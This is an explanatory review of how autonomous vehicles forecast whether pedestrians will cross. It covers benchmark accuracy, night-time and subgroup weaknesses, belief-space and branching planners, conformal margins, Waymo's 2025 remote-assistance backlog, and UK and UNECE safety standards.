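*Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025) reports typical recent scores for a network that forecasts the usual one to two seconds ahead. The shares of crossers in the table follow from the paper's reported accuracy, precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of "crossing" forecasts that are right, and *recall* is the share of actual crossers that the network correctly forecasts.

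| Test set | Clips that end in a crossing | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Accuracy of the network | Crossers caught (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD, behaviour version | 62% | 62% | 74% | 86% |
| JAAD, full version | 18% | 82% | 93% | 99% |
| PIE | 28% | 72% | 90% | 81% |

Accuracy is 19 points higher on JAAD's full version than on its behaviour version, but a program that ignores the video and always gives the same answer gains 20 points. Nearly all of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the full version's extra 2,100 people, whom nobody would expect to cross. PCPA, an older network that researchers often use as a comparison, scored 56% on the behaviour version and 77% on the full one, worse than the program that ignores the video.

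The last column matters more for safety. On PIE, the network with 90% accuracy misses 19 of every 100 people who cross. Its accuracy stays high because most people in PIE don't cross, and it recognises most of those. Among the rival networks that Li and colleagues list, the highest accuracy on PIE is 94%, and that network still misses 12 of every 100 people who cross.

Even with the same error rates, a larger share of the network's alarms would also be false on a real street than in the test, because a larger share of pedestrians there don't cross. On PIE the network wrongly flags about 7% of the people who don't cross. If only 2% of the pedestrians a car passes stepped out in front of it (an invented figure), then among 1,000 pedestrians the network would catch 16 of the 20 crossers and wrongly flag about 65 of the others, so four out of five alarms would be false.

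Like Ashayer and colleagues, Li and colleagues gave their network cues that people had written down, such as whether the pedestrian is nodding or the traffic light is red. The scores therefore don't include the mistakes a car would make in extracting these cues from its sensor data.

PSI is much harder. The best model that Jing and colleagues trained matched the raters' majority answer 63% of the time, and the weakest 51%. Every PSI case is a potential conflict, so the set has few of the easy-to-predict pedestrians who raise scores on JAAD. Giving less weight in training to cases on which raters disagreed added 1.4 points, and training on the raters' written reasons added another 1.4.

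### Four seconds ahead

Most studies of crossing prediction test no further than two seconds ahead. Vinkestijn and You (2026), in *GLANCE-LT*, found that only 14 of 40 papers tested anything longer, and only 7 reached four seconds. They calculate that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds between 30 and 70 kilometres per hour, so a warning of one or two seconds may come too late for anything gentler than an emergency stop.

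In the PIE dataset, pedestrians who crossed were only slightly more likely than those who didn't to be moving towards the road four seconds beforehand (38% compared with 30%). Head direction was more informative, as 73% of crossers had their heads turned to the road, compared with 37% of non-crossers. Standing still was more common among non-crossers (64%) than crossers (34%).

About 27% of the people in the four-second test cross. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a person will cross rises to 42% if the car detects only that their head is turned to the road, and to 32% if it detects only that they are moving towards the road. Neither probability would justify braking hard, though 42% might justify easing off the accelerator.

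GLANCE-LT's final score is a weighted average of two forecasts. The first comes from a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters. It receives eight frames tiled into one picture, with a red box around the pedestrian, and a sentence giving the car's recent speed. The prompt lists seven cues to check, including the head, the traffic light and whether other people are crossing. The model answers yes or no, and its forecast is the probability it gave to "yes". The second forecast comes from TrEP, a conventional network that uses the pedestrian's position and the car's speed.

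On PIE, the combination was 87% accurate at one second and 81% at four. At four seconds, TrEP alone was 78% accurate, and answering "not crossing" every time would have been right about 73% of the time, so the four-second forecast is still informative, but less than the 81% suggests. Vinkestijn and You also tuned the decision threshold and the weighting on half of the test set and scored the system on the other half, repeating this over 20 different splits, but a car in a new city would have no labelled data from there to tune on.

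They present the system as reading how people plan a crossing, but their own tests suggest that the language model relies mostly on the car's speed. They used the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect forecast. With all seven cues, the language model on its own scored 0.55 at four seconds. Removing the head and gaze cue left the score at 0.55, but removing the car's speed lowered it to 0.38. With the car's speed alone, the model scored 0.56.

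This is a problem because a person was driving the car in PIE. Drivers slow down for people who are about to cross and for red lights, when pedestrians tend to cross. A model that relies on the car's speed may therefore be picking up the human driver's judgement about the pedestrian. A driverless car has no such driver to copy. If its planner slows down only when the model predicts crossing, and the model predicts crossing mainly when the car slows down, the pedestrian has little influence on either. Vinkestijn and You did not test for this, and the other cues do carry some information of their own, since scores were 0.53 with the traffic light alone and 0.50 with the head alone, against 0.31 with no cues.

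### After dark

PIE contains no night footage, and JAAD has three night clips. To fill this gap, Takken and You (2026), in *NightSteps*, recorded an hour of driving in Amsterdam late one evening in May 2026 and added night-time driving videos from YouTube, filmed in New York, Buenos Aires, Hong Kong, Tokyo and Madrid. A standard detector, YOLOv8, found and tracked the pedestrians. One person then labelled 244 of them by hand, and 61 of those crossed.

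The test used 115 clips, each showing the two seconds before a pedestrian did or didn't cross. The pedestrian crossed in 32 of them. Five people with driving licences watched the clips and answered yes or no to whether the pedestrian would cross. Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.5, two general-purpose models that their makers have since replaced, did the same.

| | Accuracy | Crossers caught | "Crossing" answers that were right |
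|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, on average | 88% | 86% | 76% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 79% | 66% | 62% |
| "Not crossing" every time | 72% | 0% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 53% | 35% |

Gemini did worse than it would have by giving the same answer for every clip, and ChatGPT beat that baseline by eight clips out of 115. ChatGPT got all 20 Tokyo clips right, where people averaged 87%, but only four of those 20 pedestrians crossed. With 15 to 20 clips per city, the differences between cities are mostly noise.

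The individual failures are more instructive than the totals:

- In Amsterdam, several people stood close together in poor light. Gemini predicted that one of them would cross, and the person stayed put.
- In Hong Kong, the car approached fast and the detector picked up a pedestrian late. ChatGPT predicted a crossing that didn't happen. Gemini and all five people got it right.
- In New York, a lamppost briefly hid a badly lit pedestrian who was about to cross. All five people followed her past it, but Gemini predicted that she would stay.
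- In Buenos Aires, someone came out from behind a large object at speed and stopped at the last moment. Both models were right and all five people were wrong.
- In Madrid, a pedestrian stood waiting at the roadside and then crossed when the light changed. Everybody got this wrong, because the clip didn't show the light.

In Tokyo, on the other hand, people and models all correctly judged a poorly lit person who stood out against a bright shop window.

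Darkness clearly caused some of these errors, but Takken and You had no matching daytime clips, so the test can't show how much of the gap between people and models is due to the night. It also provides little evidence about driverless cars, which have lidar and radar and don't use a chatbot. For any system that relies on cameras, a more worrying problem is that the test included only pedestrians whom YOLOv8 had found and tracked, so people completely hidden by darkness never counted as errors.

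### Where the errors come from

Some errors arise because the camera is moving, which changes where people appear in the raw image. In a simple camera, a person's distance from the centre of the picture is proportional to how far they are to the side divided by how far they are ahead. Suppose the constant of proportionality is 1,000 pixels, and a woman is three metres to the side and 25 metres ahead of a car going at 30 miles per hour. She appears 120 pixels from the centre. Half a second later the car is 6.7 metres closer. If she has stood still, she now appears 164 pixels from the centre and seems to have moved outwards. If she has walked towards the car's path at 1.4 metres per second, which puts her on a collision course, she appears at 126 pixels and seems hardly to have moved.

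A network can correct for this if it has the car's speed. PIE supplies measured speeds, but JAAD gives only rough labels such as "moving slow" or "decelerating". When Li and colleagues removed the car's motion from their network's inputs, its accuracy on PIE fell from 90% to 83%. The loss may come partly from geometry and partly from the missing hint from the human driver, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

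Other errors happen because the person changes their mind. PIE gives each pedestrian a single intention label, which an observer can't revise as the scene unfolds. PSI allows changes, but its raters often disagreed about when they happened, so even a network that tracks intentions closely would have no agreed moment to match. A reasonable forecast can also turn out wrong. The runner in Buenos Aires, for example, may well have meant to cross until the instant of stopping.

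In *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated occlusion by deleting some of the 15 frames in the half-second of video data that a network receives. PCPA's accuracy on the PIE dataset fell from 83% with one frame missing to 70% with five missing at scattered points. The accuracy of TrEP, which uses only the pedestrian's position and the car's speed, fell from 89% to 85%. Liu and colleagues suggest that networks with more kinds of input lose more accuracy because each missing frame removes more information.

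Their own network first fills in the missing positions. It starts with random noise in the gaps and refines it step by step into a plausible path, keeping the observed positions fixed. With this step, hiding five of the fifteen frames lowered accuracy by only a point, from 91% to 90%. The method therefore works well for brief obstructions, such as a person passing behind a lamppost. But five frames last only a sixth of a second, and a child behind a parked van may be hidden for the whole half-second, leaving no observed positions from which to reconstruct a path.

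The most serious failures come from moving a trained network to new streets. Vinkestijn and You trained several networks on PIE and tested them on JAAD. They measured *AUC*, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen crosser a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crosser. Guessing scores 0.5. For predictions four seconds ahead, TrEP's AUC fell from 0.83 on PIE to 0.47 on JAAD, and PVIM's fell from 0.82 to 0.55. The vision-language half of GLANCE-LT did better on JAAD, at 0.63, but only 59 test cases were available at that range, about 20 of them crossers. Adding TrEP's forecast, which had helped on PIE, lowered its AUC to 0.56.

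One retrained language-model system in the same test had the highest accuracy on JAAD at four seconds, 70%. It achieved this by predicting that almost nobody would cross, in a set where 66% of the cases were non-crossers.

JAAD had no measured speeds, so Vinkestijn and You estimated them from the video. The estimates probably didn't cause the worse results on JAAD, since TrEP did equally well on PIE with estimated speeds. More likely, the networks had learned patterns specific to Toronto, much as the ones Schöller and colleagues tested had learned the usual walking directions in particular places. Toronto's streets are also fairly orderly. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025) presents a dataset for streets where people cross in groups and break the rules, and it labels lawful crossing and jaywalking separately. A network that has learned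 to predict crossings from crosswalks would have few useful cues on those streets.

### Who is read worst?

All the scores so far pool everybody in the test, which can hide a group whose intentions the system predicts poorly. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 pedestrians use wheelchairs, and that a network predicts correctly for 50% of them and 91% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is still about 90%. Even if researchers reported the accuracy for wheelchair users separately, the margin of error with only 30 people would be about 18 percentage points either way.

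Pu and colleagues' system missed sudden starts by children and older people, which hints that predictions may be worse for children. Children's size is probably another problem, because GLANCE-LT shrinks each frame to 336 by 336 pixels. With the camera in the example above and a frame 1,080 pixels high, an adult 25 metres away would be about 21 pixels tall after shrinking, and a child of 1.1 metres about 14. The child's head would be two or three pixels high, too few to show which way it is facing. The intention models were also trained only on the judgements of adults, all of them licensed drivers in PSI's case, and they may be worse at guessing what a six-year-old is about to do than what another adult is.

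PIE labels pedestrians as "walking" or "standing", and neither describes a person in a wheelchair. Networks that work from body pose rely on signs such as a shift of weight or a leading leg. A wheelchair user doesn't give these signs, and a person with a stiff gait or a walking frame may give them differently. A constant-velocity forecast has an advantage here because it treats a wheelchair rolling towards the kerb exactly like a person walking towards it. This is a reason to run a simple motion forecast alongside a learned one, and to brake if either predicts a collision.

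The car may also be worse at detecting people with darker skin, before it makes any prediction about them. The shop window in Tokyo shows how much a camera depends on contrast with the background, and dark skin or a dark coat contrasts less with a dark street at night. NightSteps has no labels for skin tone or clothing, so it can't be used to measure any effect of skin tone. Even if YOLOv8 missed people with darker skin more often, the scores would have looked no worse, because fewer of those people would have been included in the test.

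Rasouli and colleagues labelled the age and gender of the pedestrians in PIE, so researchers could already report how many crossing children a network misses in Toronto by day. The attributes they list don't include skin tone or mobility aids. A fair test of either would require new labels and, for wheelchair users, much more footage.

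## What should the system do when it cannot tell?

A car that cannot tell whether a woman at the kerb will cross can still compare the expected losses from stopping and from keeping its speed. Suppose the delay from stopping is a loss of 5 units and a collision is a loss of 10,000. Suppose also that a car that keeps its speed hits 5% of the people who cross in front of it, because the others hurry or jump back. If p is the probability that she crosses, keeping speed has an expected loss of p × 0.05 × 10,000, or 500p. Stopping has a loss of 5 whether or not she crosses. The two losses are equal at p = 0.01, so the car should give way whenever the probability that she will cross is above 1%.

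In the earlier calculation, that chance was 30% before she moved and 69% after a step and a glance. Both are far above 1%, so the two cues don't change the choice. To get from 30% to below 1%, the car would need evidence at least 42 times as likely from someone who is staying as from someone who is crossing. A "not crossing" forecast from the network that scored 90% on PIE is only about 5 times as likely for someone who is staying, which lowers 30% to 8%. The forecast can change the choice when the starting chance is closer to 1%. If 2% of the people on an ordinary stretch of pavement step out, the same forecast lowers the figure to 0.4%, and the car can drive on.

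Slowing down to look again is a third option, and it helps more with the woman at the kerb than a better forecast would. Suppose that slowing down adds a loss of 1 unit and leaves the car able to stop, and that a second later the car can tell from her movements whether she is crossing. The car then incurs the 5-unit loss for stopping only if she crosses, so the expected loss is 1 + 5p.

| Chance that she crosses | Keep speed | Stop | Slow down and look again |
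|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 5 | 5 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 150 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 69% | 345 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 450 | 5 | 5.5 |

Slowing down has the lowest expected loss when the chance of crossing is between about 0.2% and 80%, which covers nearly everyone whose intentions are unclear. Accurate inference is still valuable because the system has to judge the person's intentions well on a second look. At a 30% chance of crossing, slowing down is better than stopping only if the second look misses less than 1.7% of the people who cross. That limit rises to almost 9% if the lower speed cuts the risk of hitting a missed crosser from 5% to 1%.

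### Planning over beliefs

A planner can arrive at "slow down and look again" without a hand-written rule by treating the scene as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. A POMDP describes a problem in which part of the situation, such as what the woman intends, is hidden. It specifies the possible situations, the available actions, how each action changes the situation, what the sensors are likely to detect in each case, and how bad each outcome is.

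The planner starts from its current belief and simulates an action. For each thing the sensors might then detect, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule and simulates another action, repeating this until it has looked several seconds ahead. It averages each plan's penalties over the simulated futures, carries out the first action of the best plan, and starts again. Slowing down scores well because the car can then stop if the pedestrian steps out or speed up if she turns away.

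The difficulty is the number of futures the planner must consider. *Think Fast* (2025), a paper on robots that intercept flying objects, credits Bai and colleagues with an early planner of this kind for driving through crowds, which reasoned about pedestrians' intentions and replanned three times a second. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 4.5 metres between those updates. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) plans eight seconds ahead and gives its car nine two-second manoeuvres (three paths, each unshifted or shifted a metre to the left or right). Four manoeuvres in a row give 6,561 possible sequences, not counting what anyone else might do.

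*Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (2026) shows some ways a robot in a crowd can save computation. For each nearby person, the robot assigns probabilities to a fixed list of destinations, starting with all of them equally likely. It includes only the nearest few people in its search and plans its next movement while carrying out the current one.

Vec-QMDP uses QMDP, a well-known shortcut that treats all uncertainty as if it will vanish after the next action. The table above is based on the same assumption about the second look. The shortcut makes planning fast, but it assumes that every action reveals the same information, so the planner does not favor movements that would reveal more. A QMDP planner may slow down to keep its options open, but it will not slow down in order to find out what the woman wants.

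### Plans that branch

A branching plan prepares for a few possible futures without searching through thousands. *CoPlanner* (2025) defines such a plan by its *branching time*. The car follows a single path until that time, and the plan then has a separate path for each future. When someone is standing at the kerb, the car drives on in one branch and stops in the other, so the shared path must leave it able to do either.

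Suppose the woman is 25 metres ahead and the car must stop two metres short of her. At 30 miles per hour, hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 13 metres, so the car can hold its speed for another 10 metres, or three quarters of a second, before it must brake. At 22 miles per hour, braking would take 7 metres and the car would have 1.6 seconds, about twice as long to watch her.

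*Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) tests branching plans on a simulated car passing pedestrians who may each cross the road. Ten pedestrians can cross or stay in 1,024 combinations, but the car's stopping point depends only on the nearest one who crosses. The planner therefore needs only 11 branches, one for each pedestrian who could be the nearest to cross and one for nobody crossing. If each has a 15% chance of crossing, the nearest crosser is the first pedestrian with probability 15%, the second with probability 0.85 × 0.15, or about 13%, and so on. The branching planner drove faster and scored better on the planning objective than one that always assumed the nearest pedestrian would cross, and it could still stop when needed. Each additional branch improved the results by less.

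The design requires the car to stop at a safe distance in every branch where somebody crosses, however unlikely that branch is. The branches' probabilities affect how fast and how smoothly the car drives in the meantime.

### Moving in order to learn

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, distinguishes passive plans, which treat the forecast of other people's behaviour as fixed, from active plans, which model that behaviour as a response to the car. An active planner can also choose a movement to learn from how people respond.

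Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a planner that lets a self-driving car test whether another driver is paying attention. Besides the usual rewards for driving well, the planner rewards actions by how much they are expected to reduce the *entropy*, or uncertainty, of the car's belief about the driver. With two possibilities, entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely, about 0.47 bits when one has a 90% probability, and zero when one is certain.

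The planner predicts how an attentive driver and a distracted one would respond to each movement, and favours movements that would make them respond differently. If the car stays in its lane, either driver would carry on, so the planner can't tell which one it is. If the car edges towards the other lane, an attentive driver brakes or speeds up, while a distracted one keeps going. The planner also generated two other movements, braking slightly in front of the other driver and inching into a junction.

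Eight people aged 21 to 26 tried this in a driving simulator, sometimes focusing on the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Probing gave the car a more accurate estimate of whether the driver was attentive than watching did, for both attentive and distracted drivers. When the driver was distracted, the car backed off, for instance by returning to its own lane.

Sadigh and colleagues didn't test whether people would accept being probed this way, and they note that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive. Inching towards a pedestrian would be worse, because she has no car to protect her. Slowing down early is a gentler probe, but it may persuade her to cross. The car then learns how she responds when it makes room for her, which may differ from what she intended before it slowed.

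A reward for information can also distract a robot from its job. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) compares its method with a similar planner, which may keep exploring situations it is unsure about even when they are unlikely to reveal the person's goal. The paper's own method gives each situation a fixed score for how much it reveals. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) applies probing to driving and combines detection of ambiguous intentions with a measure of risk.

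### When people defy the forecast

All these planners depend on a model of how people behave, and the model may be wrong. When a person moves unexpectedly, the forecast that Fisac and colleagues use becomes less certain. This changes the robot's plan, because the planner rejects any path on which the probability of a collision exceeds 1% at any point.

To test this, they recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared their adaptive quadcopter with one that always trusted its forecast and another that never did. When people walked straight to the expected place, all three did about equally well. When people walked round a spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive quadcopter kept further from them and arrived sooner than the other two. When people headed for a destination missing from the model, it was no safer but several seconds faster.

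The 1% limit is looser than it looks. It applies to each moment, so a path with several risky moments can pass even if its total risk exceeds 1%. Fisac and colleagues accept this because the robot keeps replanning. The limit also applies to the chance of a collision, whereas the 1% at the kerb was the chance that someone would cross. Since the car hits only 5% of crossers, under a 1% limit on collisions it could keep its speed past anyone less than 20% likely to step out. That limit may be acceptable for a small quadcopter flying at a quarter of a metre per second, but hardly for a car.

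### Guaranteed error rates

*Conformal prediction* adds a margin of error to any forecasting method, including a neural network that nobody fully understands. An engineer takes, say, 99 recorded encounters and measures how far each forecast was from where the person went. To cover 95% of new cases, the engineer picks the 95th smallest error, which might be 0.9 metres. The planner then keeps the car out of a circle of that radius around each forecast position. If new encounters come from the same mix as the recorded ones, the person will be inside the circle at least 95% of the time.

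Like a pooled accuracy score, that rate is an average over everybody, so the circles could miss every wheelchair user without breaking the guarantee.

The condition about the same mix is also hard to meet because the car changes how people behave. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) demonstrates this with a simulated pedestrian who moves away from the car and a forecast deliberately designed to leave out this reaction. When the margin was calculated once from old data, the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed inside it throughout fell to near zero. The driving looked more efficient because the margin was too small. The paper widens the margin to allow for how much each new plan could change the pedestrian's behaviour.

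*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) instead simulates how people would react to each plan the robot considers, and recalculates the margin from those simulations. The guarantee then depends on how accurately the simulation represents people. *When Environments Shift* (2026) adds that a change in traffic density, visibility or social norms can also make the recorded data unrepresentative. A margin calculated in Toronto would need checking before use in Hong Kong.

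### People who may be there

Sometimes the car can't determine whether there is a pedestrian at all. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) treats this as another hidden variable in a POMDP. For each obstacle, the car estimates the probability that someone is behind it, where that person would be, and how close the car would have to come before they moved.

The kerb arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much caution this justifies. A child who runs out from behind a van leaves little time to react, so suppose the car hits half of such children if it keeps its speed. If slowing still counts as a loss of 1 unit and prevents the collision, slowing is worthwhile whenever the chance that a child is about to run out exceeds about 1 in 5,000.

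*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) avoids estimating that chance. Its planner assumes that the vehicles it can see will keep their speed, but it accepts a path only if the car could also stop for something just outside its view. In the simulation, a vehicle was stopped behind the crest of a hill. A planner that considered only visible objects couldn't stop in time, while the paper's planner had already slowed down.

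This works for a stationary vehicle because the car can match its speed to the length of road it can see. With 10 metres of clear road, a delay of 0.2 seconds and hard braking, it can stop in time from about 23 miles per hour. A moving child can appear much closer than 10 metres. A child running at 2.8 metres per second who becomes visible one metre from the car's path reaches it in 0.36 seconds. To be sure of stopping by then, the car would have to pass every parked van at about two and a half miles per hour.

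Test results also depend heavily on how much time the car has to react. In *OnCue* (2026), a simple car-following planner hit the pedestrian in all 16 tests of one type that left half a second between the pedestrian's appearance and the collision. With 1.5 seconds or more, it hit the pedestrian in at most 20% of tests. Its collision rate for the whole set was 18.8%, but this fell to 6.5% after a correction for the unusually large share of tests with little time. An overall collision rate for hidden pedestrians therefore depends as much on the choice of tests as on the planner.

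Developers can also train caution into an end-to-end system. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) builds pairs of training examples for models that turn camera images and text into driving. In one example, a pedestrian emerges from a hidden spot and the car stops. In the other, nobody emerges, and the car passes slowly and then speeds up again. The car approaches the spot the same way in both, so the model learns to slow down for the hidden spot itself, before anyone is visible.

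### The freezing robot problem

A robot that makes room for every possible movement of every person may have nowhere left to go. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called this the *freezing robot problem*. In a busy enough crowd, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

A robot that forecasts each person's movements separately becomes less certain with every second it looks ahead, until the areas where people might be cover the whole floor. Trautman shows in his doctoral thesis that the robot can get stuck even with perfect forecasts. Suppose two people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder and fill a corridor. A perfect forecast of where they would go if the robot weren't there leaves no gap. In reality, they would each move over a little and let it through. The forecast omits their readiness to make room, so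 the robot waits for an opening that would appear only if it moved.

Trautman and Krause's solution is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. The planner draws a possible path for each person and for the robot. Every pair of paths then gets a weight at each moment:

1 − α·exp(−d / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model discourages closeness. The weight is close to 1 when they are far apart and falls to 1 − α when they meet. The planner multiplies all these weights by the probabilities of the separate paths, and the robot takes the next step of its own path in the most probable combination. In the corridor, the most probable combination may have both people shifting slightly and the robot passing between them.

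Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a robot had to travel six metres through the crowd. They gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face because people had hardly noticed the first version. They counted a run as unsafe if an operator had to stop the robot because it was within a metre of someone and neither was giving way.

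| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Infers people's destinations, ignores cooperation | 126 | 63% |
| Models cooperation, does not infer destinations | 89 | 28% |
| Does both | 108 | 19% |

The robot benefited much less from knowing where people were going than from expecting them to make room. The planner that ignored cooperation tended to creep along the walls, where it got into trouble. A more cautious planner, which only drove straight ahead at a safe speed, was never unsafe, but it stopped making progress above 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8, the cooperative planners failed as well. The operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably made the crowd more careful.

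A robot can avoid some freezing without relying on cooperation. *Frozone* (2020) identifies pedestrians who are likely to block the robot and steers the robot around the area they are heading for. The method is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre, and the paper acknowledges that freezing is hard to avoid completely in denser crowds. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) concludes that navigating dense crowds requires a model of how people and robots avoid one another.

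Joint planning is risky because a robot can learn to count on people getting out of its way. Suppose a car's model predicts that 70% of people at the kerb will step out if it slows, but only 0.5% if it holds its speed. By the earlier arithmetic, the expected penalty is 1 + 5 × 0.7, or 4.5 units, for slowing and 500 × 0.005, or 2.5, for holding speed. The plan with the lower penalty is therefore to intimidate people into staying where they are. The 0.5% who step out anyway will include people who haven't seen the car or misjudge its speed. People might also learn to exploit a car that always gives way, so predicting how they respond cannot determine who should yield.

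Some researchers use simulators in which a robot gains nothing by pushing through a crowd, because the simulated people don't react to it. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses one with 20 people who avoid one another but not the robot. They share 144 square metres, or about 0.14 people per square metre, far sparser than the crowds that stopped the cautious robot in the cafeteria. A robot that does well in this simulator has learned not to force its way through, but it hasn't shown that it can get through a crowd that would have made room for it.

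### Asking a human

If a car is still uncertain after it has stopped, it can request *remote assistance*, which is advice from a human elsewhere who does not steer the car. This is too slow to help with the woman at the kerb, who will have crossed before anyone answers. It suits slower problems, such as a blocked lane or a broken traffic light, as long as few cars need help at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes asked a human to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion.

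Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It reported no notable problems in the first hours, but requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. It logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the figures don't show how many stops were due to unanswered requests.

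The effects reached people who had nothing to do with the cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's line for first responders, and that first responders had to move two cars themselves. When the city held its hearing in March 2026, Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. That may be enough when cars get stuck for unrelated reasons, but not when many get stuck at once. If all 70 operators are on shift and each request takes one minute, they can handle 70 requests a minute. If 100 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits more than four minutes.

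Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That is fair in that each car did what its designers intended, but the design relied on the assumption that a stopped car does little harm, which is true of one car but not of hundreds. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out in a commentary that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to fix if the system handles each car separately.

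Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment and has since reduced the need for them. It can now mark a whole area as having no power, so its cars send fewer requests when crossing dark traffic signals there. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an alert.

### Worst cases or probabilities?

One argument for planning for the worst case is that the small probabilities that matter are hard to check. Suppose a network puts a group of pedestrians' chance of crossing below the 1% threshold. To be 95% confident that it is right, researchers would need to see about 300 such people without one crossing. For the 1-in-5,000 chance of a child behind a van, they would need to see about 15,000 vans without a child behind any of them. Those observations would also have to come from similar streets, because some networks did no better than guessing when researchers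 tested them on footage from elsewhere.

Another argument concerns who bears the consequences of a mistake. The 5 units of delay fall mostly on the passenger and the traffic, while most of the 10,000 falls on the woman, who had no say in setting either number.

However, no car can plan for every conceivable event. Someone has to rule out people dropping from bridges and children running at 10 metres per second, and those are judgements about probability even if nobody writes down a number. If the car plans for a long list of worst cases, it crawls past every parked van or freezes in a crowd. The San Francisco power cut also showed that stopping can put other people at risk.

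The branching planners suggest a sensible division between what should be fixed and what can depend on probabilities. The car should be required to be able to stop for anyone it can see, whatever the forecast. For people who may be hidden, the requirement has to include a stated limit, such as how fast a child might run out and from how close. Within those limits, the planner can use probabilities to decide how early the car slows and how soon it speeds up again. Stating the limits openly lets a regulator, or a parent on the street, see them and object that they are too low.

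## Who should give way, and how far?

A car that can stop for the woman at the kerb still has to decide whether it should. Traffic law settles this partly by where she is standing and leaves the rest to the driver's judgement. For a driverless car, engineers have to turn that judgement into numbers, such as how suddenly a pedestrian might step out and how much her time counts relative to the passenger's.

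### Right of way and the duty of care

In Great Britain, drivers must give way to a pedestrian who has stepped onto a zebra crossing (a striped crossing without traffic lights). Since 2022 the Highway Code, the official guide to the rules of the road, has also advised drivers to give way to people waiting at a zebra crossing or waiting to cross a side road that the driver is turning into. In the Code, "must" means a legal duty and "should" means advice that a court can take into account. The woman therefore has a stronger claim to priority once she has stepped off the pavement than while she is waiting on it.

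California's vehicle code gives priority to pedestrians crossing in a crosswalk, including unmarked crosswalks at intersections, but they must not suddenly step in front of a car that is dangerously close. Away from crosswalks, pedestrians must yield to any car near enough to be an immediate hazard.

Drivers owe pedestrians care in all these places. California's code requires this explicitly, and the negligence rule from Donoghue leads to much the same result in Britain. If a pedestrian crosses in the wrong place and the driver has time to brake, the pedestrian's mistake doesn't excuse the driver for hitting her.

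### The standard for automated vehicles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. Officials will use it to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and it must be written with the aim of making such vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government published a draft in June in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the consultation was due to close on 9 September, and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027.

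The draft sets the standard at that of a careful and competent driver, although the Act would allow a higher one. The government argues that this is already better than the average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It adds that nobody has defined a higher standard that officials could measure. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence warned that very cautious cars might provoke human drivers into driving more aggressively.

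Several of the ten draft principles concern bystanders. Cars should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, behave in ways that other road users understand, and be considerate around pedestrians, especially children, older people and disabled people. They should also not increase risk disproportionately for any one group. An average over all pedestrians can hide such an increase. If developers use data from human drivers, those drivers should be sober, attentive and law-abiding. Otherwise a model could copy drivers who don't stop at crossings. However, no principle specifies how long a car should wait for someone without right of way.

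The international standard is similar. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must support their safety claims with a structured argument and evidence. The draft text quoted in the British consultation calls for systems to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The British government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027.

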